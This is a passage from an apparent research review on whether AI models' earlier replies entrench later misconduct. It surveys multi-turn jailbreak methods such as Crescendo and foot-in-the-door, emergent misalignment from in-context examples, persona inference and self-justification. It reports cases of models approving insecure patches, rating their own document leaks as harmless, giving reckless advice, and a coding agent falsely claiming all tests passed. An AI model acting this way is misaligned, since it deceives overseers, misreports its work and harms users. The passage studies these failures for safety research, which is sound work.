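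The choice of judge accounts for much more of the foot-in-the-door attack's reported success. Researchers usually have another model judge whether a reply is harmful, and each attack came with its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three judges agreed, the attack's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o and from 71.1% to 12.0% on GPT-5. This rule excludes any reply that even one judge considers harmless, so these figures may be too low. But under the same rule, the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers, fell only from 74.2% to 64.8% on GPT-4o. Many of the foot-in-the-door conversations seem to have ended in replies that only a lenient judge would call harmful, and such replies are poor evidence that small concessions lead to large ones.

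### What the user contributes

Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks' components. They started from Crescendo and swapped in one component at a time from the other attacks, keeping the budget, target models and judges fixed. The method of writing the user's messages made the largest difference. The rules for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry or start over made moderate differences.

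Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks with the strongest message-writing, compose each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three prepare their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapting to the conversation may explain the gap, although the methods also differ in other ways.

The model's replies can also lead to later misconduct by helping the attacker adapt. The attacker can learn from a reply which subject the model will discuss, or find a detail to ask about next, and would still know this if the reply were deleted from the context. The reply would have contributed to the later failure, but not because the model read its own words, so this would not be entrenchment.

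The order of the user's requests matters for some models. In a second experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of preliminary questions the same and changed only which questions they asked or in what order. On Llama-3, the final harmful request succeeded 82% of the time after questions of rising harmfulness, 48% after questions in mixed order and 46% after mild questions throughout. On three of the seven models, rising order did no better than one of the alternatives. These results count against the idea that a long conversation is enough for a jailbreak to succeed. They do not separate framing from entrenchment, because changing the order of the questions also changes the order of the answers.

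Measurements inside a model point more clearly towards framing. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks depend partly on a self-reinforcing process in which the model conditions on its own earlier responses. Their test conversations give the model a role to play and approach the harmful subject in softened language. In Llama-3-8B, they tracked the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. Its measured value fell from 2.35 for the original harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 by the third.

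About 94% of the fall had therefore happened by the end of the first turn, when the model had at most one reply of its own to read. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this initial drop to the role and the framing, and conclude that safety can fail without gradual erosion. They think the model's conditioning on its own replies becomes the main cause afterwards. They may be right, since a small further change could matter in a model already close to complying. But if each concession weakened the model's resistance a little, we would expect a more gradual fall.

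### How much history an attack needs

If earlier compliance drives later compliance, removing the earlier turns should make an attack fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B by replacing each conversation with repeated single requests that had no history. The attack's success rate fell by 25.5 percentage points, more than when they removed any other component. Removing the role lowered it by 17.8 points, and removing the softened wording lowered it by 11.6.

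Removing the conversation history lowered the attack's success rate by 25.5 points, from 94% of requests to a little more than two thirds. History clearly contributed, but most requests still succeeded without it. The researchers removed the user's earlier messages as well as the model's replies, so the drop reflects the combined effect of losing both.

In a further test, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed what came before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier scenes or cut some of them. Keeping only the last two scenes led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, which does not fit well with a simple account in which each additional concession adds to the pressure. They suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes a distraction once the opening is removed.

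Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured more directly how much of a conversation an attack needs. They took successful attacks, deleted the user's earliest messages and ran the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. They looked for the shortest sequence that worked about as well as the original. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, this sequence contained 51% of the user's messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

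The measure uses the shortest sequence that works, so a lucky rerun can make an attack seem to need less history than it does. The early messages may also have helped the attacker find the later ones. Even so, in many of these conversations the model's earliest replies were not necessary for the final failure. The result is weaker evidence about recent replies, because the model wrote new replies to all the remaining messages.

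Extra history can even hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues gave attacks that had failed after five turns another five. For X-Teaming, continuing from the failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Going back to the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points when all the earlier messages were kept, and by 17.4 points when only the messages needed to reach that turn were kept. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 25.1% with the full history and to 33.9% with the shortened one. The early part of a failed attack may contain refusals or partial refusals, which would explain why dropping it helped.

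Weng and colleagues had found something similar in their own attack. Dropping the early requests and keeping the later ones worked better than keeping the early ones and jumping from there to the most harmful. They took this to show that self-corruption must be smooth. The result would also follow if the final request looked acceptable mainly because of the last few messages before it.

Some attacks need almost no conversation history. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. Against four small open models, between 63% and 71% of harmful requests succeeded in the first turn, when the model had no earlier outputs to be consistent with. The attacker's training gave an extra reward for early success, so these figures show what is possible rather than how jailbreaks usually unfold. But when Feng and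 colleagues removed that reward, the average success rate on the one model they retested fell only from 93.0% to 90.4%.

The 40 techniques included a group that rely on an existing relationship, such as foot in the door and public commitment. This group accounted for at most 2.5% of successes on each of three models and 7.8% on the fourth, Mistral-7B. Storytelling and logical argument accounted for far more. The attacker chose which techniques to use, so some may have had few successes because they were rarely tried. Still, an attacker that was free to exploit commitment succeeded mostly with other methods.

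Many multi-turn jailbreaks also work without the model's replies. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model and rewrote the user's messages in each as a single message. These single messages often matched or beat the original conversations, with success rates up to 17.5 percentage points higher. Part of the advantage may come from extra tries, because the combined score uses the most harmful result from three versions of each message. If each version succeeded 60% of the time independently, at least one of the three would succeed 94% of the time.

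These experiments show that a jailbreak can succeed without earlier compliance by the model. They do not settle whether earlier compliance makes a jailbreak easier. A well-framed request might succeed in one message, while a weaker version of it might succeed only after the model has complied with something milder.

### Changing only the model's side

Researchers have changed only the model's replies, as Li and colleagues did with "Acknowledged", more often in ordinary tasks than in jailbreaks. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting a model's earlier answers about a video improved the final answers of all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and inserting wrong answers biased later answers.

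The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which examined what happens inside Llama-3-8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training meant to interrupt harmful output from within the model. Earlier research had found that single-message attacks succeeded against the version with circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks, which are multi-turn, succeeded 54.2% of the time.

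Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to know why the circuit breakers did not trigger. They trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless replies based on the model's internal activity as it processed them. They used 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind for training, and the classifier was more than 99% accurate on new ones. Then, for each of five successful Crescendo conversations, they fed the model the same final, harmful reply with varying amounts of the preceding conversation.

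As the researchers restored more of the earlier turns, the classifier labelled a smaller share of the final reply's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first turn restored. The words of the reply had not changed, so the earlier turns must have altered how the model represented them. Something in the history made the model represent a harmful reply more like a harmless one, which would explain why neither refusal training nor the circuit breakers stopped it.

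Bullwinkel and colleagues moved the entire history, including the assistant's replies, into one user message. The results were nearly identical, so for these two models it made almost no difference whether the earlier replies were labelled as the assistant's. This agrees with what Nam and colleagues found for factual problems. It also counts against explanations based on commitment or self-perception, which both require the earlier act to be one's own.

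Bullwinkel and colleagues then restored the model's earlier replies but masked them, so that the model could not draw on them while processing the final reply. This is the only test among these jailbreak studies that withholds the model's own earlier replies while keeping every user message. In some conversations, including one about making an illegal drug, the classifier then rated the final reply as more harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it seem less harmful. In others, masking had a much smaller effect, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible. Replacing the whole history with a blunt statement of the harmful request had a large effect every time.

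The masking result is evidence that a model's own replies can weaken its defences, but it comes from five conversations, all successful jailbreaks, and two versions of one small model from 2024. It also concerns how the model represents an existing reply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure whether the model would have refused more often with its earlier replies masked. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on single exchanges may respond to some feature of long conversations other than harmlessness.

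Weng and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether it matters that a model wrote the earlier replies itself. They took complete conversations from successful attacks on one model, including its replies, and presented them to other models. The attacks still worked in 64% to 85% of the cases they describe, so an attack can evidently succeed on a model that did not write the earlier replies. They did not test the same user messages without the borrowed replies, so it is unclear how much the replies contributed.

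### Refusals that persist

A model's earlier replies can also make it behave better. Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal at different points in their test conversations and kept the final request the same. The model complied less often wherever they put the refusal, especially when it came late or replaced the opening scene. Replacing the opening scene may also have removed some of the user's framing, but the late refusals seem to have changed only the assistant's side of the conversation.

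Another of their results points the same way but is harder to interpret. When they disabled the attack's retries, the failure rate fell by 19.7 percentage points. This change left refusals in the record but also gave the attack fewer tries, and either could have contributed to the drop.

A model that has refused once might keep refusing because it continues the pattern of its earlier turns, or because of the information in the refusal. A refusal usually includes a statement that the request is harmful, which reveals something about the user's purpose that the framing was meant to hide. A note from the user admitting the same thing might have the same effect. A researcher could test the two explanations by comparing a refusal that gives its reason with one that only declines.

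Persistent refusals also complicate the comparison between escalating and repeated requests. The model mostly complied in the escalating conversations and presumably mostly refused in the repetitive ones. Some of the 53-point gap on GPT-4o could therefore come from earlier refusals making the repeated requests less likely to succeed, rather than from earlier compliance making the escalating ones more likely to. Replacing the model's replies in the escalating conversations with neutral text would avoid this problem, but none of these studies reports such a test. It would also need conversations whose later messages still make sense without the original replies, and Crescendo's often do not, because they refer back to what the model has just said.

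## Explanations that need no motive: continuing a pattern and inferring a character

A coding agent may repeat its false claim that all 215 tests passed even if it isn't trying to cover up or defend what it did. Two simpler accounts explain the repetition by how language models predict text. In pattern continuation, the model extends a regularity in its context. In character inference, the earlier turns change what sort of speaker the assistant appears to be, and the model writes what that speaker would say next. "Inference" here means only that the model's probabilities shift as if it had drawn a conclusion.

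### Continuing a pattern

If a context lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change. The ability comes from training on ordinary documents, which mostly continue as they began, and the model can continue bad patterns as well as good ones.

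Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in running totals led to more wrong answers, and they suggest that this effect has the same origin. In both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. For models that do not reason before answering, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while telling the models to check their answers did not fully remove it. But removing the earlier turns would help under almost any explanation, so this result is only weak evidence for pattern continuation.

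More examples usually strengthen in-context learning, but not at a steady rate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked three small open models whether they would say various statements. Before each question they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist would. The first few examples changed little. Then the probability of an answer in character rose steeply, and finally it levelled off. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, their equation is

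ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where p is the probability of an answer in character and N is the number of examples. The starting point b is strongly negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids. The weight of the first example is γ, and α makes each further example count for less. With invented values of b = −4.6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 1% with no examples, 9% after five, 50% after 21 and 96% after 60. For Llama-3.1-8B, the full equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with probabilities that the researchers had not used to fit it.

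Safety training may therefore make misconduct unlikely at first without making it impossible. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, developed a related equation and found that it accurately predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. But in both studies the researchers supplied the examples, often far more than the one or two lapses an ordinary conversation might contain.

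### Inferring a character

During its first stage of training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including honest experts, fraudsters and fictional robots. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On their account, once a reply has begun to comply with a harmful request, the model treats the Assistant as someone who is complying and writes the rest of the reply to match.

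A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the assistant is one of two characters. The misbehaving one has a starting probability of 1% and misbehaves in half its turns. The good one misbehaves in 0.5% of its turns. After one bad turn, the probability of the misbehaving character is

(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 50%

and the forecast of misconduct in the next turn is

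0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.005 ≈ 25%

| Turns so far | Probability of the misbehaving character | Forecast of misconduct next turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One bad | 50% | 25% |
| Two bad | 99% | 50% |
| One bad, then one good | 34% | 17% |

The same arithmetic explained why bad turns cluster in logs even when no turn influences another. A reader's inference from a log doesn't affect the conversation, but a language model writes by sampling from its own forecast. If an earlier turn raises the forecast of misconduct from 1% to 25%, it causes the same rise in the rate of misconduct.

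The result depends heavily on how rarely the good character misbehaves, because a bad turn is stronger evidence of the misbehaving character when the good one almost never produces it. If the good character misbehaved in 5% of its turns instead of 0.5%, one bad turn would raise the probability of the misbehaving character to only about 9%.

A bad act is also weaker evidence of a misbehaving character when someone asked for it, because a good character might have complied too. If the good character would comply with a certain request 80% of the time and the misbehaving one 95% of the time, compliance raises the probability of the misbehaving character only from 1% to 1.2%. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training. Models trained to write insecure code tend to become misaligned more broadly, but models trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly request it do not.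 If the same holds within a conversation, an unprompted lie should increase later misbehaviour more than compliance with a harmful request would.

This closely resembles Bem's self-perception theory, in which a large payment makes an act weaker evidence about the person who did it, as an explicit request does here. But Bem's theory is about what a person concludes from her own acts, so she should learn nothing about herself from a stranger's lie. A language model draws conclusions about the assistant in the text, whoever wrote the assistant's lines. The model is therefore in much the same position as the students who judged someone else's attitude from Bem's recording.

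The two accounts are hard to tell apart by counting examples. With α set to zero, the equation from Bigelow and colleagues has the same form as the calculation above when every earlier turn is bad. They also found a similar curve when the examples taught a model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, a task that involves no character. A better test is whether the misconduct spreads to other topics. A model that continues a narrow pattern of bad investment advice should give more bad investment advice, while one that has inferred a reckless character should also give reckless advice about friendship.

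### Misalignment from examples in the context

Researchers first observed this kind of spread in fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a chosen set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people, which they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in the context could produce emergent misalignment without fine-tuning. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

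Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the format of such examples matters. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 other questions. When the answers appeared as a written-out dialogue for the model to continue, 30.6% of its replies were misaligned after the investment advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. Fewer than 1% were misaligned when the same answers appeared as documents to consult.

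The effect was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. This looks more like a reckless character than a habit of giving bad financial tips, although the model could also be continuing a broader pattern of reckless answers.

Another experiment is closer to a test of entrenchment because it used real chat turns instead of a dialogue typed into one message. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers either in earlier assistant turns or in the output of a tool. In some runs, the final message also asked the model to continue the earlier style, attitude and way of deciding. The table shows the share of misaligned replies to a further 35 unrelated questions.

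| Model and topic of the harmful answers | Assistant turns | Assistant turns, asked to continue | Tool output | Tool output, asked to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, investments | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, investments | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The assistant's own earlier answers had little effect on its replies about unrelated topics when it was not instructed to follow them. This is a problem for the simple character account, because several reckless answers in a row should make a reckless character almost certain. Typed-out dialogues had led Gemini to give misaligned replies to the same 35 questions 53% to 68% of the time. The markers around real chat turns may tie the text to the default Assistant character established by training, while a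 typed script leaves the speaker's character less settled. The experiment did not test whether the models would keep giving bad investment advice, so narrower entrenchment remains possible.

The high rates in the "asked to continue" columns resemble those in *History Anchors*, where models followed a harmful record mainly when the developer told them to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction following could explain the high rates. When the same instruction was paired with safe answers, it produced no misaligned replies, which is what instruction following would predict. A description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, was about as effective at producing misaligned replies as harmful documents with an instruction to imitate them. This result is compatible with both the character account and instruction following.

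Susceptibility also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in a smaller test with 32 replies per condition. More examples did not always lead to more misconduct. With investment advice, Gemini's misalignment rate was about 40% after two to eight examples but 8% after 64, as it refused more often. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with only one set of examples, so the later ones may have been less effective, but the decline is inconsistent with a rate that always rises as examples are added.

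### Whether the character holds together

The strongest evidence that models represent characters comes from fine-tuning. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned on stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits as assistants. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) identified patterns of internal activity associated with misaligned characters, one of which largely controlled whether fine-tuned models misbehaved. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. These results show that changing a model's weights can change the character it takes on, but they do not show that one bad reply in a conversation can do the same.

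If misconduct came from a single malicious character, a model's description of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful examples. They asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also had it answer 350 questions ten times each and counted how many questions received at least one harmful answer.

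Models trained on risky investments, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, and their worst answers were harmful for 87% to 93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned description, although their worst answers were harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When shown one of its own replies beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if it was harmless, but only 14% if it was very harmful.

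The second group counts against a single malicious character whose traits all appear together. Early measurements inside the models also suggest that they represent harmful behaviour and self-description separately. The character account could still hold if the character is deceptive and so claims to be aligned, but an account that fits both honest and false self-descriptions gives little basis for predicting either.

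*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found a closer match between self-ratings and behaviour in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. Models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions became more harmful and rated themselves as more harmful. Further training on correct answers lowered their average harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, so their self-rating recovered much further than their behaviour. The two studies also differ less than their main findings suggest. On similar self-rating tests, the insecure-code models in this study averaged 0.36, and the models in the other study that claimed to be aligned scored 0.28 to 0.41, intermediate values that a forced choice between two descriptions would not show.

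Evidence from models without this extra fine-tuning is mixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from roles such as a ghost or a hermit. In simulated conversations with three open models, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. If so, a character that emerged in one reply might not last.

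Another experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. The researchers assigned the models 275 roles and asked a harmless question, then a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Roles at a similar distance also differed, with "demon" leading to more harmful replies than "angel". But the assigned role could have shaped both replies, so the correlation does not show that the first reply affected the second.

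### Lock-in in companion dialogues

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied a slower kind of change. Companion chatbots can encourage users to seek support from other people, or present themselves as a user's only support. Chen used system prompts to establish one stance or the other in small open models over conversations of up to 36 turns. Chen then replaced the prompt with a generic one and continued both kinds of conversation with identical neutral messages.

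The two groups stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The difference stopped growing after about six turns, and it persisted when the turns that had established the stance were shuffled. When Chen added turns that disturbed the stance, deleting them restored the earlier state, but the stance hardly recovered if they stayed in the context.

Character inference would produce much of this. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the calculation above, and once one character is nearly certain, more evidence for it changes little. Neutral turns that either character would write don't change the probabilities. Pattern continuation could produce the same results, since the equation for examples depends on their number regardless of their order, and it also levels off.

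The lock-in may not depend on the assistant's replies. Chen's histories also included the user's turns, and a user who has said they are alone has given the model information that stays relevant. In a comparison using the same procedure, the user's preferences and facts about the user persisted at least as strongly as the relational stance. Separating the influence of the assistant's replies from that of the user's messages would require replacing the replies and keeping the messages.

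Human raters agreed well on extreme replies but hardly at all on those in the middle of the scale, so the method can't reliably track a gradual slide. Most of the conversations were also artificial. When Chen started from an existing dialogue with a stance of dependence and used no special prompt, the stance persisted. But no such stance formed in dialogues based on real human support sessions, where the supporters had referred people to others. The study also doesn't establish that lock-in weakens safety more generally. In a separate safety test on two other models, introducing a conflicting third party made no significant difference.

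### Predictions about inserted text, authorship and repair

Changing the record in specific ways distinguishes the two accounts better than adding more bad turns does. The predictions below assume the simplest version of each account.

| Change | Continuing a pattern | Inferring a character |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else inserts a bad assistant turn | Same effect as identical text from the model | Same effect, if the turn reads as the assistant's |
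| The same words carry another author's label | Some effect remains, because the pattern is still there | Much weaker effect, because the words describe someone else |
| The assistant clearly corrects the bad act | Small effect, as one good example among the bad ones | Large effect, if a misbehaving character would rarely do this |

The character account does not easily explain the results of the prefill-awareness experiments on inserted text. If text that seems foreign gives little evidence about the assistant's character, models that detect an insertion should be more likely to resist it. But for everyday choices, detection and resistance were almost unrelated.

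The evidence on whether it matters who wrote the earlier answers differs by model. When asked to continue, Grok followed the assistant's earlier answers far more than identical answers from a tool, as character inference predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemini followed both about equally, which fits pattern continuation better. In the *Pigeonholing* experiments, labelling earlier answers as the assistant's made a difference for opinions but not for factual problems, which may be because opinions reveal more about a speaker's character than wrong answers do.

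A turn in which the assistant corrects itself should separate the accounts most clearly, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen tested one. In the worked example, an ordinary good turn is weak evidence, because the misbehaving character also behaves well half the time. After one bad turn, it would take about seven good turns to bring the probability of that character back to 1%. Openly admitting and correcting the bad act would be stronger evidence if the good character would do so half the time and the misbehaving one only 1% of the time. After one bad turn, it would lower the probability of the misbehaving character from 50% to about 2%, and the forecast of further misconduct to about 1.5%. After two bad turns, the same admission would leave the forecast at 34%.

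These figures depend on the invented rates, and an admission would be weaker evidence if manipulative characters often made one. Still, they suggest that a model's quiet return to good behaviour may be less reassuring than it looks. In the test that placed models partway through records of sabotage, most usually stopped, but few acknowledged what had happened. If character inference is right, a silent return leaves most of the evidence against the assistant in place, so the next turn is riskier than it would be after a correction. Pattern continuation predicts little difference between a silent return and a correction.

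## Whether models judge their own acts more kindly

A model can keep misbehaving because it continues a pattern in its earlier outputs or infers a character from them, and neither requires it to judge what it has done. Self-justification requires the model to judge an act more kindly because the act is its own.

A model's high rating of its own work proves little, because the work may be good. Even a higher rating inside the conversation than outside it could come from the layout, since a model may go easier on any text under the assistant's label. If R is how favourably the model rates a text, the part due to authorship is

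[R(own text, assistant's turn) − R(own text, user's turn)] − [R(other's text, assistant's turn) − R(other's text, user's turn)]

Suppose a coding agent rates its own false test report 7 out of 10 in the original conversation and 4 when a user pastes it into a new one. Suppose it also rates another model's false report 5 when the report appears under the assistant's label and 4 when it appears in a user's message. The report's placement then accounts for one of the three extra points, and authorship accounts for the other two. Some well-known studies of self-justification in models don't vary all of these factors, and some don't vary the author at all.

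### Code reviews and leaked documents

Khullar and colleagues come closest to supplying every term in the formula. They tested ten models with three layouts. In the baseline, the model rates an action that appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn layout, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn layout, the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

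Much of their evidence comes from patches (proposed changes to a program). GPT-5 rated patches it had written for problems from real software projects, whose own tests show whether a patch works. In the baseline, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, compared with 50% for guessing. The chance fell to 92% in the previous-turn layout and 89% in the same-turn layout. Ratings rose more for faulty patches, which a review most needs to catch, than for working ones.

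Two other tests involved harmful acts. In the first, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code to encourage insecure practices, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout presented it as the model's own. In the second test, an email assistant at a simulated company could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction, with a leak rated riskier when it appeared as the model's own action, were five to ten times less common.

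Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. When the patch was in a user's message, crediting it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Who actually wrote the patch mattered more. When models rated each other's patches as well as their own, patches in the assistant's turn got higher ratings mainly when the model rating them had written them. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished good GPT-5 patches from bad ones equally well in all three layouts.

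Layout alone therefore does not explain the results for code. However, according to an appendix, the researchers told the rating model when a different model had written the text. If they always did so, that label could explain why the bias did not appear for other models' patches, even if the models did not recognise their own work.

The bias was also less consistent outside code. With prewritten answers to ethical questions, seven of the ten models judged a text more harshly when it appeared as their own. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. In 200 prewritten computer-use situations, such as phishing emails, some models underrated the risk of actions they had not generated. But the researchers excluded cases in which the model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. In those cases the model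 would probably have judged the action severely, so excluding them may exaggerate the leniency, much as Festinger and Carlsmith's exclusions may have exaggerated the effect of paying participants one dollar to lie.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias. Reasoning had protected Qwen3 models from their earlier wrong answers in the running-total experiments, but a model has to look at a patch to rate it.

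### Confidence in a visible answer

Long patches may contain stylistic clues to their author. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having the model answer with a single letter. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then sent a second message inviting it to change its answer. This message either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, and its answer either agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

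Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden from it and 13.1% when they were visible. With the advice blanked out, it never changed a visible answer, while the reported averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, was 0.21 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could see its answer. This increase was overconfidence, because seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence about the city, and its confidence with the answer hidden and no advice was already almost exactly right on average.

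The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a human tendency to favour an option because one chose it. They tested three other explanations:

- Simple copying. They gave the model two numbers, asked which was even, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was still reading the question. But this task was much easier than the latitudes, and a model might copy more when it is unsure.
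- A preference for text in the context over knowledge from training. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the context. The model still changed fewer visible answers than hidden ones, 17.2% against 33.2%.
- A pull towards any earlier answer. They told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It now changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so the bias had vanished.

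The last test comes closest to changing the author of an act while keeping the act the same. But the new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so the model may have given the answer little weight for that reason rather than because another model wrote it.

A statement about authorship removed the bias here but made little difference to code ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study. These findings may be compatible because Khullar and colleagues labelled text in a user's message as the model's own, while Kumaran and colleagues said that the model had not written an answer that would otherwise have looked like its own. A label may be enough to stop a model from treating a text as its own, but not enough to make it accept a text from elsewhere as its own.

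The bias extended beyond one small model. Showing models their earlier answers lowered the rate at which they changed them by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. All of these models are old, and none of the questions involved moral judgment, so overconfidence about a latitude, for example, doesn't show that a model excuses its own acts.

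### Too much weight on criticism

The same experiments found a bias in the opposite direction. If a model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, its confidence should fall to

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.75 and a = 0.70, confidence should fall by 0.19, to 0.56. When Gemma 3 12B's answer was hidden, its drops in confidence averaged 2.58 times the correct size, which in this example would leave it at about 0.27. Its response to agreement was almost correct, at 1.10 times the ideal.

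When its own confidence was below 0.77, Gemma also usually switched to the answer of an adviser that was right only 50% of the time on a two-way question. Such advice is no better than a coin toss and should not have changed Gemma's answer.

Models were less likely to change an answer they could see, but the size of this effect varied widely. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed 85.0% of its answers if they were hidden from it but only 39.2% if they were visible, and o1-preview was similar. GPT-4o changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones, so its bias towards its own answer almost disappeared when the adviser disagreed.

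Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But if deference were the whole explanation, Gemma would also have given too much weight to agreement, and it hardly did.

These results make it hard to call models stubborn. The agent with the false test report might defend it when asked for a rating, then drop it as soon as the user objected. Dropping it would not show that the agent had rechecked the test output, because it might drop a true report just as quickly.

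### GPT-4o's essays on Putin

The best-known claim that a model justifies itself comes from a version of the induced-compliance experiment, in which people write essays against their own opinions. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) report a 2024 experiment in which they had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions. Its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had argued.

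In a second study with 900 runs, the researchers varied the instructions. In some runs, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of essays on one side and would find the other more useful. Compared with the statistical essay, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.75 standard deviations when the model had this nominal choice and by 2.01 when it had none. A critical essay lowered them by 1.83 with the choice and 1.37 without it. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored the essays for quality, and differences in those scores did not account for the effect of choice.

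These numbers are not comparable with human results, which are much smaller. A standardised difference divides the change in the average score by the spread of the scores. Repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than a group of people do, so the same change on the rating scale gives a larger standardised difference. A one-point shift is 2 standard deviations if the spread is half a point, but only 0.67 if the spread is a point and a half.

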